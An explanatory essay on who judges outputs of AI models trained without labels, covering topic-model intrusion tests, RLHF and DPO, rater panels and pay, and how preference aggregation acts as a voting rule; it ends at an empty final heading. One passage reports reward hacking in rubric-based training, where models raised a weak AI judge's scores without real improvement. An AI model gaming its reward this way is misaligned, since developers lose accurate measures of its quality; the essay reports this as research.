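# Who should evaluate the outputs of AI models trained without labels, and why the choice matters

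## What do people have to judge when a system learns without labels?

In unsupervised learning, an algorithm looks for patterns in data that nobody has labelled. In supervised learning, it learns from examples that people have labelled, such as thousands of photographs each marked as showing a cat or a dog. The algorithm predicts a label, compares it with the person's label and adjusts. Labels are slow and expensive to produce, while unlabelled text and images are cheap to collect in huge quantities, which is a large part of why the biggest AI systems do most of their learning without labels. But when such a system produces output, there are no labels to check it against, so someone has to look at it and decide whether it is any good.

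Clustering is the simplest case. A researcher might want to sort 10,000 news articles into twenty groups. The algorithm turns each article into a list of numbers, such as counts of its words, and groups articles whose numbers are close. One common method, k-means, assigns each article to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its articles, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The algorithm isn't given topics such as sport or politics, so its groups may match those topics or something of no interest, such as article length.

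Researchers usually call the way language models learn self-supervised, because the data supplies its own answers. The training program takes a passage of text, hides the next word, and has the model assign a probability to every word that could come next. It then adjusts the model to give the real word a higher probability. After a very large number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. A model that has had only this training is called a *pretrained model*.

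### What the training score measures

Both methods have a score. For clustering, it is the average distance between an article and the centre of its group. For next-word prediction, it is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A model scores 0 if it was certain of the right word, about 0.7 if it gave that word a probability of one in two, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Researchers also compute the score on text kept out of training, to check that the model has not just memorised its data.

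These are measures of fit, and a result can fit the data well without being useful. In clustering, putting each of the 10,000 articles in its own group reduces the average distance to zero, which is a perfect score, but the grouping is useless. With language, the difference between fit and usefulness is less obvious and matters more. Suppose half of the pages that answer some question repeat a popular mistake. The model with the best possible score gives the mistake a probability of one half, and a model that always gave the right answer would score worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example, in which developers want a model to have information about a misconception that half of people hold but do not want it to assert the misconception half of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang,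 Wu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the objective of predicting the next word of a web page from that of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

A good prediction score is still useful, since a model picks up most of its knowledge of the world by predicting text. But a developer cannot tell from that score whether a particular answer is true, helpful to the person who asked, or acceptable to give.

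### The intruding word

Researchers faced this problem with topic models well before modern chatbots. A topic model takes a collection of documents and produces "topics", each a list of words with probabilities, then describes every document as a mixture of those topics. Political scientists and historians use the topics to find themes in collections too large to read. No collection has a single correct list of topics, so for years developers compared models mainly by how well the models predicted unseen documents, and showed a few sensible-looking topics alongside the results.

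In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether models that predicted better also produced topics that people could understand. They took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word with low probability in that topic but high probability in another, so that it would not stand out merely for being rare. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one did not belong. Given dog, cat, horse, pig, cow and apple, nearly everyone picks apple. When the topic's own words have nothing in common, people can only guess. A topic's score is the fraction of people who find the intruder. In a second task, people saw a document's title and opening sentences along with four topics, and picked the topic they thought the model had rated improbable for that document.

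The study tested three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, completed each set of ten tasks for 7 to 15 cents. The correlated topic model generally predicted best, coming first in five of the six comparisons on one measure of prediction and in three on the other. People did worst with its topics on both kinds of task. Across the models, better prediction tended to go with topics that people found harder to understand. In one topic, from a different model, the top five words were *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*. Seven of the eight workers named *taxis* as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic.

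Chang and colleagues point out a possible confound. The correlated topic model looks for topics that resemble each other, so its intruders may have come from closely related topics and been harder to spot.

Human tests are slow, so developers soon looked for a score that a computer could calculate instead. They settled on "coherence", which measures how much more often a topic's top words appear near each other in a large reference collection than chance would predict. Early work on older models found that coherence rose and fell with human scores. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) later examined forty papers that claimed more coherent topics from newer models built on neural networks, and found that none included a systematic human evaluation.

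So they ran a human evaluation with at least fifteen people per topic. They calculated that the eight workers in the 2009 study were too few to detect differences reliably, so that study's general lesson is more trustworthy than its exact ranking. One neural model scored clearly higher on coherence than another neural model and a classical one. In the human evaluation, it did better than the classical model at word intrusion, but the classical model got better direct ratings. About one time in five, even the best automatic measures reported a difference between models where the human scores showed no meaningful one.

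Part of the explanation is who was judging. The winning neural model tended to produce narrow, specialised topics, and people were familiar with its words only about 70% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the other two models. One topic contained *bedroom*, *bath*, *taxes*, *broker* and *weeks*. Only 23% of people found the intruder word, even though the topic is a real one, drawn from the newspaper's property listings. A regular reader of those listings would presumably have done better.

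Newer work has mostly found an even weaker match between coherence and human judgement. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) had people recruited online do roughly what a social scientist does with a topic model: read some of a topic's documents, name the category, then say how well further documents fit it. The standard coherence score's ranking of topics was almost unrelated to the human ranking (correlations ran from −0.18 to 0.01, where 1 would be full agreement). Language models were much better substitutes for people, and the best of them were statistically indistinguishable from one human annotator. But a substitute for one annotator can't show how much a group would disagree, and such disagreement is among the clearest signs of a bad topic.

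Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, applied the intrusion test to a specialised collection of nearly 17,000 articles from philosophy of science journals, with philosophy students as judges. Of six kinds of model, the one with the highest coherence scored lowest on word intrusion, at 69%, and the one with the second-lowest coherence scored highest, at 90%, though the confidence intervals are wide. Another automatic measure, which tracks how little the topics overlap, matched the students' judgements reasonably well, so some automatic substitutes may work. Developers have to check each one against people's judgements, and again when the models or the subject matter change.

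### Where people judge a language model

A topic model produces a few dozen lists of words, while a language model answers anything that users type, and its developers use judgement at several points. An *evaluator* is any person or AI whose judgement they use. *Raters* are the people they recruit or pay to judge, whom many papers call annotators or labelers.

| Point of judgement | What the evaluator does | Use |
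|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Writes a good answer for the model to imitate | Training |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two or more outputs for the same prompt | Training, sometimes testing |
| Rubric | Scores an output against a written list of criteria | Training or testing |
| Red-teaming | Writes prompts meant to draw out harmful outputs, and judges what comes back | Testing, often training afterwards |
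| Pre-release testing | Rates the finished model or tries out what it can do | Testing |
| User feedback | Clicks thumbs up or down, or reports a problem | Training or testing |

The last column matters because a mistaken judgement in training changes the model for everyone who uses it, while one in testing leaves the model unchanged but misleads the people who decide whether to release it.

InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chatbots, relied on human judgment both to train the model and to test it. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, a pretrained model, and hired about forty contractors. The first stage of training used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and the second used the contractors' rankings of outputs for about 33,000. The final stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. For the test, raters compared outputs on prompts from customers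 whose data had not been used in training. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the full-size GPT-3.

The researchers also ran the comparison with raters who had produced none of the training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This check was sensible because once a set of judgements has gone into training, a high score from the same raters partly measures how well the model fits those raters. Keeping testing separate from training is hard in practice, because a developer who finds a fault in testing naturally wants to train it away, and then needs a fresh test.

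### From a judgement to a changed model

*Preference tuning* means changing a model so that it produces outputs its evaluators favour. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of the tides for a ten-year-old, and the model has produced a short answer and a long one.

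1. *Judge.* Three raters read both answers. Two prefer the short one.
2. *Aggregate.* The developer turns the three judgements into one signal. A majority rule records "short is better" and drops the dissent; another rule might keep the two-thirds share.
3. *Fit a reward model.* The developer trains a second model on many thousands of such results, until it can predict, as a single number, how well an output would do with the raters. It can then score outputs that no rater has ever read.
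4. *Tune.* The language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, shortens this process. The developer still collects and aggregates comparisons, but then adjusts the language model on them directly. Each comparison raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the adjustment is largest where the model has the pair in the wrong order. This one tuning step replaces both the separate reward model and the tuning that relied on it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as removing the separate reward model. Coyne describes it as leaving out the tuning too, which is less exact, since the language model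 still changes in response to the comparisons. DPO makes little difference to the question of who should judge, because the raters' comparisons and the rule for combining them still determine what the model learns to prefer.

### Where a program can check the answer

In much of mathematics and programming, developers no longer need people to judge each output. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against unit tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the right results. The outcome becomes the reward used in training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) says this approach gives precise rewards but depends on having a verifiable truth to check against.

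Even with a checker, people still have to make some judgements. A developer may care about style, consistency or length as well as correctness, and a checker does not determine what to reward or by how much, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. A correct final answer also does not guarantee sound reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that adds rubrics to mathematical training to penalise faulty steps that happen to lead to the correct answer.

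No program can check a letter of condolence or advice on whether to leave a job against a known solution. Human judgement matters most for tasks like these. Developers get it from comparisons or, increasingly, from rubrics, and often use an *AI judge* (a model that rates outputs in place of a person) to do the scoring. A rubric breaks one vague question into many smaller ones, such as whether a medical answer mentions the main side effects. Somebody still has to choose the criteria, and choosing them badly does measurable harm. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific tasks using scores from one AI judge, then had a panel of three leading AI models score the results. When the training judge was weak, its scores rose a great deal but the panel's did not. Among other errors, the weak judge gave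 full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion.

A stronger training judge reduced that problem without removing it, but the rubrics caused a separate one. Even strong judges using the rubric favoured answers that judges without a rubric rated worse overall. The answers had become more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. A better judge would not have fixed this, because the judge was already applying the rubric's criteria.

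## Who evaluates model outputs today, and under what conditions?

A developer's *panel* for a task is the set of raters whose judgements it uses. Two papers from early 2022, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, describe their panels in unusual detail. Both panels were small, and the two companies chose them in very different ways. Rating model outputs has since become an industry with tens of thousands of workers, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists and leaked documents.

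### OpenAI's forty contractors

OpenAI recruited the roughly forty contractors who judged outputs for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Ouyang and colleagues chose them from a larger pool using a four-part screening process. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own answers on both tasks. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, with a target score of at least 6 out of 7. The researchers applied these cut-offs loosely. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers used this question partly as a substitute for demographic selection, because the company could not legally hire on demographic criteria.

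A candidate who often disagreed with OpenAI's researchers about which answer was better was unlikely to get the job. Such a test removes both careless people and careful people who see things differently, because either can get a low agreement score.

Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest were of seven other nationalities. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

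The contractors OpenAI had screened for agreement with its researchers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time when they judged the same outputs. Separate raters brought in only for testing, who had not been screened, agreed with each other slightly more often, 77.3% of the time. So the screening did not produce raters who agreed more with each other, at least on this measure.

To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so most labels recorded one person's choice rather than a majority vote, and any disagreement went unrecorded. Another contractor would have chosen differently roughly a quarter of the time, but the reward model's training data mostly didn't show which cases those were.

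The contractors' judgments depended on OpenAI's instructions as well as their own opinions. When they produced training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers also revised the instructions during the project, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and generally told contractors to skip tasks they lacked the expertise to do. Ouyang and colleagues accept that the model therefore learned the researchers' own preferences to some extent.

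### Why Anthropic did not filter for agreement

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's raters held open-ended conversations with a model and, at each turn, chose the better of two responses, or the more harmful one if their task was to provoke bad behaviour. Most raters were experienced US workers recruited through Mechanical Turk, and the rest came from Upwork. About twenty workers had produced some 80% of the early data. The researchers read those workers' conversations and kept the workers whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They did not check whether the workers' choices matched their own.

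They had several reasons. They guessed that people who wrote well and led interesting conversations would also be better judges, and writing is quick to assess. They also hoped that a large, varied set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. Finally, the standard way to check workers is for researchers to label a small sample themselves, treat those "golden" labels as correct, and see which workers match them. That is easy when everybody judges the same items, but it did not suit this task because each worker was creating new ones.

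The researchers tried having workers review each other's conversations. Workers who raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between two responses gets harder as the conversation gets more sophisticated. A filter based on agreement would have penalised some of the people whose conversations were most useful. The researchers then tried to predict workers' skill in conversation from their skill as reviewers, but the predictions matched the researchers' own spot-checks poorly.

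Afterwards, the researchers compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 examples and agreed with them about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with InstructGPT and similar work, though OpenAI's 72.6% figure for InstructGPT measures how often contractors agreed with each other rather than with researchers. They add that they got their results without sophisticated quality controls. That's true, but part of the evidence for those results was crowdworkers' own preference for the finished model.

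The workers had detailed instructions not to reward false statements, but the researchers did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses containing broken web links.

Anthropic's panel was quite different from OpenAI's. Of the 28 regular workers who answered a survey, 19 were white and none was over 54. In a wider group of 115 occasional workers, 82% were white. The researchers had tried recruiting internationally on Mechanical Turk and thought the data was considerably worse, but they based this on spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

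### Specialists and general raters

Developers now get much of this labour through companies that recruit, pay and supervise workers on their behalf. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor are among the best known. Mercor's clients include OpenAI and Anthropic. According to AI Productivity, a website that summarises industry news, Mercor has more than 30,000 active contractors and pays them over $1.5 million a day in total. If these figures are right, contractors earn an average of about $50 a day, roughly an hour's pay at the rates Mercor offers many specialists, which suggests that most of them work far less than a full day.

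Some newer work involves designing tasks. In an OpenAI project called Stagecraft, 3,000 to 4,000 specialists in fields such as soil science, music composition and commercial flying create realistic assignments based on their own jobs, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026). Each specialist invents a person with a job to do, specifies the goals and finished products, and writes the prompts. Handshake AI, which runs the project, reviews each submission twice, and OpenAI reviews it a third time before using it for training. One contractor told Business Insider that everyone knew they were "basically training AI to replace us" (*Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT on everything from farming*, 2026).

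Rubrics also allow people without specialist knowledge to evaluate outputs. Nieman Lab interviewed a journalist who works in half-hour blocks on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers. She reads real, anonymised conversations with products such as ChatGPT and Meta AI and scores the responses against a rubric. For a cover letter, she checks the grammar, the tone and whether it covers the experience the job requires. The conversations are often about mathematics or health, where a journalist may be able to apply the rubric but not tell whether the answer is right.

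These accounts fit the view that developers are moving from asking people which answer is better to asking them to specify what a good answer contains. They don't measure how far this shift has gone, and in some of the largest reported projects, raters still compare answers side by side.

Google uses thousands of general raters, employed through the Hitachi-owned company GlobalLogic, to rate and moderate the output of its chatbot Gemini and its AI summaries of search results, according to a Guardian investigation quoted at length in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025). Google also buys rating work from Accenture and used to buy it from Appen, so its raters are typically employed by other companies. The Guardian interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers, which is enough to establish that a practice exists but too few to show how common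 it is among thousands of raters.

### Project Lily

The most detailed recent account of rating comes from two reports on OpenAI, which the technology news site 404 Media published in September 2026 and based on leaked documents and interviews with contractors. The first, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), describes hundreds of contractors who read real users' conversations with ChatGPT and rate possible replies. Crossing Hurdles, a recruitment agency, finds the workers, and Mercor pays them.

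A rater chooses a task from a dashboard and sees the user's prompt, which may include a whole conversation. The username is missing, but a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user sometimes appears above the prompt and may give the user's location. The rater then works through three stages:

1. Read the prompt.
2. Summarise in a sentence what the user wants.
3. Compare four replies, note at least three points on which they do or don't match the behaviour that OpenAI wants, score each reply and justify the choice in writing.

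Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian summary of the report, describes the scale as 1 for an unacceptable reply to 7 for one that would be hard to improve. InstructGPT's raters also scored overall quality from 1 to 7. Raters on Project Lily are supposed to pay closer attention to medical, legal and financial answers that cite no sources.

According to Cox, the guidelines say that replies should reflect the user's intent, help accurately, and be clear, natural and suitably warm. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai reports that raters should also mark down mechanical prose, misplaced emoji, excessive flattery and any suggestion that ChatGPT has human experiences or feelings. So a rater has to decide when warmth becomes flattery while guessing what a stranger intended. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that raters may misread what a user wanted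 because they did not write the request themselves.

One rater in North America described the work as repetitive and told 404 Media that the guidelines changed often and were sometimes hard to reconcile. Changing guidelines also affect the data. If the standard for a score of 6 changes between March and May, identical scores from those months can mean different things, and a reward model trained on both will average the two standards.

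OpenAI told 404 Media that it first runs conversations through Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. OpenAI acknowledges in its description of the filter that it can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references. The setting that allows conversations to be used for training is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users, who can switch it off. It is off by default for business and education plans. According to Punto Informatico, OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked whether it had explicitly told users about this kind of reading. The leaked documents also do not identify the model that the ratings will train, according to *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT*, an article about the same report on the Moldovan site Point.md.

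Other developers also allow people to review users' conversations. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that people review conversations from users whose settings allow it, and Google acknowledges that people may review some saved Gemini chats. Meta's contract workers read users' conversations with its chatbots, and some told Fortune that users disclose private details, including their real names (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*).

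### Pay and security

Reported pay varies by a factor of more than ten, mostly with the worker's expertise.

| Work | Reported hourly pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist helping to build a health-care tool, through Mercor | Up to $250 | AI Productivity |
| Poet working on emotional expression, through Mercor | $150 | AI Productivity |
| Specialist on Project Stagecraft | $50 or more | Shopifreaks |
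| Rater on Project Lily, North America | More than $50 | Báo Gia Lai |
| Marketer writing video captions, through Mercor | $45 | AI Productivity |
| General rater on Outlier | $17 to $20 on most projects | Nieman Lab |
| Data labeller on a Meta project, through Mercor | $21, cut to $16 in late 2025 | AI Productivity |

The figures come from individual workers, advertisements and second-hand summaries, so they give a range, not an average. An older and much lower figure comes from TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. Those workers labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a detector for toxic text. This was ordinary supervised learning, but it helped make ChatGPT usable.

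Workers can't reliably predict their income from the hourly rate if their hours are unreliable. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account by someone from the television industry, describes a project that was supposed to provide 20 hours a week for two months. The writer got 10 hours a week for two weeks, with constant interruptions, before the company ended the project one morning without notice. The pay cut on the Meta project also followed the sudden end of another project, and in April 2026 Meta stopped working with Mercor after a data leak there, according to Punto Informatico. Many of the data workers the reporter Karen Hao interviewed for a short documentary wanted to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation, according to Futurism.

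Journalists are more likely to hear from workers with a grievance. When OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT contractors, the answers were more positive. Of the 19 who replied, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and two were neutral, and all 19 were glad to have done the work. That survey has the opposite bias, because OpenAI was paying the people it surveyed and more than half of them did not reply. The contractors also had direct contact with the researchers, which someone working through an agency and a data company may not have.

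### Raters who use AI to rate

Developers that pay for human judgement may be getting AI output instead. For 404 Media's second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 people according to an internal document. Two of the three said that companies had dismissed people for using AI to do the work, and one of them said it happened all the time. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

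Raters who use AI are hard to catch. The companies employ other contractors to review the raters' work. Under the guidelines, these reviewers can't use AI detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable. They look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell a rater why they suspect AI, because that would make it easier to hide. The reviewers can't use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. In 2022, by contrast, InstructGPT's raters sometimes used a translation service to judge simple prompts in languages they did not speak.

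These dismissals don't show how many raters use AI. They include only the people who were caught, and some of those may have done the work themselves but worked fast and used a lot of dashes. Cox connects the practice with "model collapse", in which models get worse after training on AI-generated text. That worry applies most directly to contractors who write example answers. A rater who has a chatbot choose the scores causes a different problem, because the developer ends up with an AI judge that it did not select, test or know about. Adding raters may not fix this. If many of them consult the same chatbot, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging their scores will not remove those mistakes.

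A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox about rating at random or deliberately choosing the worst response. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, given the hundreds of other people rating. Some arithmetic supports the doubt, if everybody does the same amount of work. Suppose conscientious raters pick the better of two answers 75% of the time. If one rater in ten chooses at random, the better answer still wins 72.5% of comparisons. If one in ten picks whatever looks worse, it wins 70%. But in a project like Anthropic's in 2022, where about twenty people supplied 80% of the early data, a single prolific saboteur could have spoiled around 4% of it.

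None of this proves that OpenAI's models have gotten worse. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* makes the same point about model collapse.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI used to publish more about its raters. In 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported the demographics of 21 of them, who were more likely to be white and American, and argued that panels should include members of the groups a model will affect. The InstructGPT paper followed in 2022 with its survey, screening criteria and excerpts from the instructions. For GPT-4 and the work that followed, *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers reveal about their methods, found no further information about the raters. (The survey also slips on InstructGPT, giving 53% as the share of raters based in Southeast Asia. That figure is the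 share who described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian.)

The size, pay and guidelines of Project Lily became public through leaks and anonymous interviews, because the contractors weren't allowed to speak to the press. In 2022, Anthropic also told workers not to share any details, at the start of its instructions for provoking harmful responses, but it then published those instructions itself. The reports on Project Lily still don't establish most of what an outsider would need to know to assess the panel, including where the raters live, how often they agree, how many people judge each reply, and how OpenAI combines the scores.

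There is very little evidence on whether rushed, badly paid or confused raters produce worse models. Bai and colleagues noticed that Mechanical Turk's payment by the task encouraged quicker conversations than Upwork's hourly pay. Mechanical Turk workers supplied at least 80% of their data in a typical week, but they did not compare models trained on the two groups. Ouyang and colleagues said that researchers needed to study how instructions and the design of the rating interface affect a model's behaviour. The journalism documents raters' working conditions but not their effect on models.

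A direct test would be to give similar raters the same prompts and outputs, vary only the pay, the time allowed or the clarity of the instructions, and train a separate model on each set of judgements. Comparing existing projects can't replace this test, because the raters paid $50 an hour and those paid $16 also differ in training and in the kind of work they do. The resulting models could differ because of pay, training or the kind of work.

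## How do evaluators' judgements become a model's behaviour?

Even careful, honest and well-paid raters would disagree, and a developer would still have to turn their choices into one model. Developers usually do this with a mathematical method borrowed from statistics, where it is used to rank things that people have compared in pairs. When raters want different things, the method acts as a voting rule, even if the developer doesn't think of it as one.

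### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each output a number called its reward, *r*. The chance that a rater prefers output x to output y depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = r(x) − r(y)

This is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives x a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding 10 to every reward does not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap between rewards.

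To train a reward model, the developer adjusts it until it gives the highest possible probability to the choices that raters made. If raters compare x and y many times and prefer x in a share *p* of the comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The formula assumes that all raters share one set of rewards and that any disagreement between them is noise. But x could beat y 73% of the time because everyone slightly prefers it, or because 73% of people always choose x and 27% always choose y. The formula gives a reward gap of 1 in both cases. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the reward function of a "mythical user", who may not resemble anyone on the panel.

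If the tuning step then works perfectly, the tuned model follows another formula:

tuned probability of x = starting probability of x × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

β (beta) is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. A small β means a weak penalty, so that even small differences in reward have large effects. Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1.

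Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this formula. Rearranging it gives an output's reward as β times the logarithm of its tuned probability divided by its starting probability, plus a term containing Z. Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, because that would require summing over every possible text. But Z is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels when one output's reward is subtracted from another's. The Bradley-Terry model uses only these differences, so a developer can use it to fit the language model directly to evaluators' comparisons. DPO therefore also assumes that everyone shares the same rewards.

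### Two panels, two models

Suppose x is a reply with a joke in it and y is the same reply without the joke. Raters in group A choose x 60% of the time, and raters in group B choose it 5% of the time. One rater judges each comparison, and every rater judges the same number. If 70% of the panel belongs to A and 30% to B, raters choose x in 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 5% = 43.5% of comparisons. The table compares this panel with one that is 90% A. In both cases, the model starts out equally likely to produce x or y.

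| Panel | x wins | Reward gap | Tuned model gives x, β = 1 | Tuned model gives x, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% A, 30% B | 43.5% | −0.26 | 43.5% | 7% |
| 90% A, 10% B | 54.5% | +0.18 | 54.5% | 86% |

With β at 0.1, one model rarely jokes and the other usually does, even though nobody in either group has changed their mind. The preferred reply changes when B's share of the panel passes about 18%. On a panel of forty raters, the size OpenAI used for InstructGPT, x narrowly wins if seven belong to B and narrowly loses if eight do.

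Pooling comparisons can favour the smaller group's choice. B's preference can prevail with less than a fifth of the panel because its members almost always choose y, while A's members are close to indifferent. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *MaxMin-RLHF*, that the best-fitting single reward model reproduces the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback.

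The tuned model's behaviour also depends on how the developer combines the ratings. If three randomly chosen raters judge each pair and the developer records only the majority's choice, x wins about 40% of the recorded comparisons with the 70/30 panel, and the tuned model's share of jokes falls from 7% to 2%. With the 90/10 panel, the share rises from 86% to 94%. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting with keeping every rating and found that the choice had measurable effects in real models.

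### How tuning can drop a minority's preference

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that the tuned model matches the reward model's preferences only when β is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to produce every output. In their example, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. With no penalty for straying from the starting model, the tuned model gives the 51% answer every time, even if the reward model captures the split perfectly. By the formula above, the tuned model gives that answer 60% of the time when β is 0.1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.01.

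A strong penalty keeps the tuned model close to what the starting model already did, which may not be what the minority wants. Suppose the starting model jokes only one time in ten. With β at 1, the 90/10 panel raises that to just 12%, although x wins most of its comparisons. If the starting model never produces a particular output, no reward can make the tuned model produce it. Xiao and colleagues call the complete loss of a minority preference "preference collapse".

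They looked for the conditions that lead to collapse in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two responses and calculated how likely the starting model was to produce one rather than the other. The probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. Part of the reason may be length, since a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words and so shrinks as the text gets longer. This makes the result weaker evidence that opinions disappear, because a model can express the same opinion in a huge number of texts, and the opinion can be probable even if each text is improbable.

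Chakraborty and colleagues prove a different result, which they call an impossibility theorem. They compare a model tuned on one pooled reward with the model that scores best on a particular group's own reward. Under their assumptions, including that rewards are a linear function of an output's features, there is a minimum gap between the two models' scores on that group's reward, with the pooled model scoring lower. This minimum gap grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the feedback shrinks.

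They also trained reward models on comparisons from two groups with conflicting tastes, changing only the ratio between the groups. GPT-4 simulated the raters. The table gives the share of each group's choices that the reward model predicted correctly.

| Majority to minority | Majority's choices | Minority's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
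| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

When majority raters outnumbered minority raters two to one, the reward model already predicted the minority's preferences no better than chance. Tuning a language model with it would push the model towards outputs that the minority dislikes about as often as it likes them. Simulated raters follow their assigned tastes more consistently than people do, so the tastes of real groups would probably overlap more and the minority would lose less.

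### An accidental Borda count

With only two possible outputs, the one that wins more comparisons gets the higher reward, but this is not guaranteed with three or more. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of "hidden context", which is anything that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model as an input. Hidden context includes who the rater is and which instructions they were following, so pooling ratings from before and after a change in guidelines would create it.

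They proved that in this situation the reward model ranks outputs by Borda count. In a Borda election, a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks them above a rival. For a reward model, an output's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the other outputs.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies in the order x, y, z, and 40% rank them y, z, x. Reply x beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, so its average is 60%. Reply y beats x in only 40% but beats z every time, so its average is 70%. Reply y therefore gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer x to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of work connecting voting theory with machine learning, lists this among the known failures of Borda voting that preference tuning also has.

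Choosing y isn't obviously a mistake, since nobody ranks y last and 40% of raters rank x last. The effect of z is harder to defend. Nobody ranks z first, yet without it x would beat y by 60% to 40%, so the winner depends on which other outputs the developer happens to show raters. Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% who prefer x pretended to prefer z to y, y's average would fall to 40% and x would win.

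The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give each output any reward. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also repeats Dai and Fleisig's caution that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce endless related outputs and changes while developers are still collecting comparisons.

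### What the average user can lose

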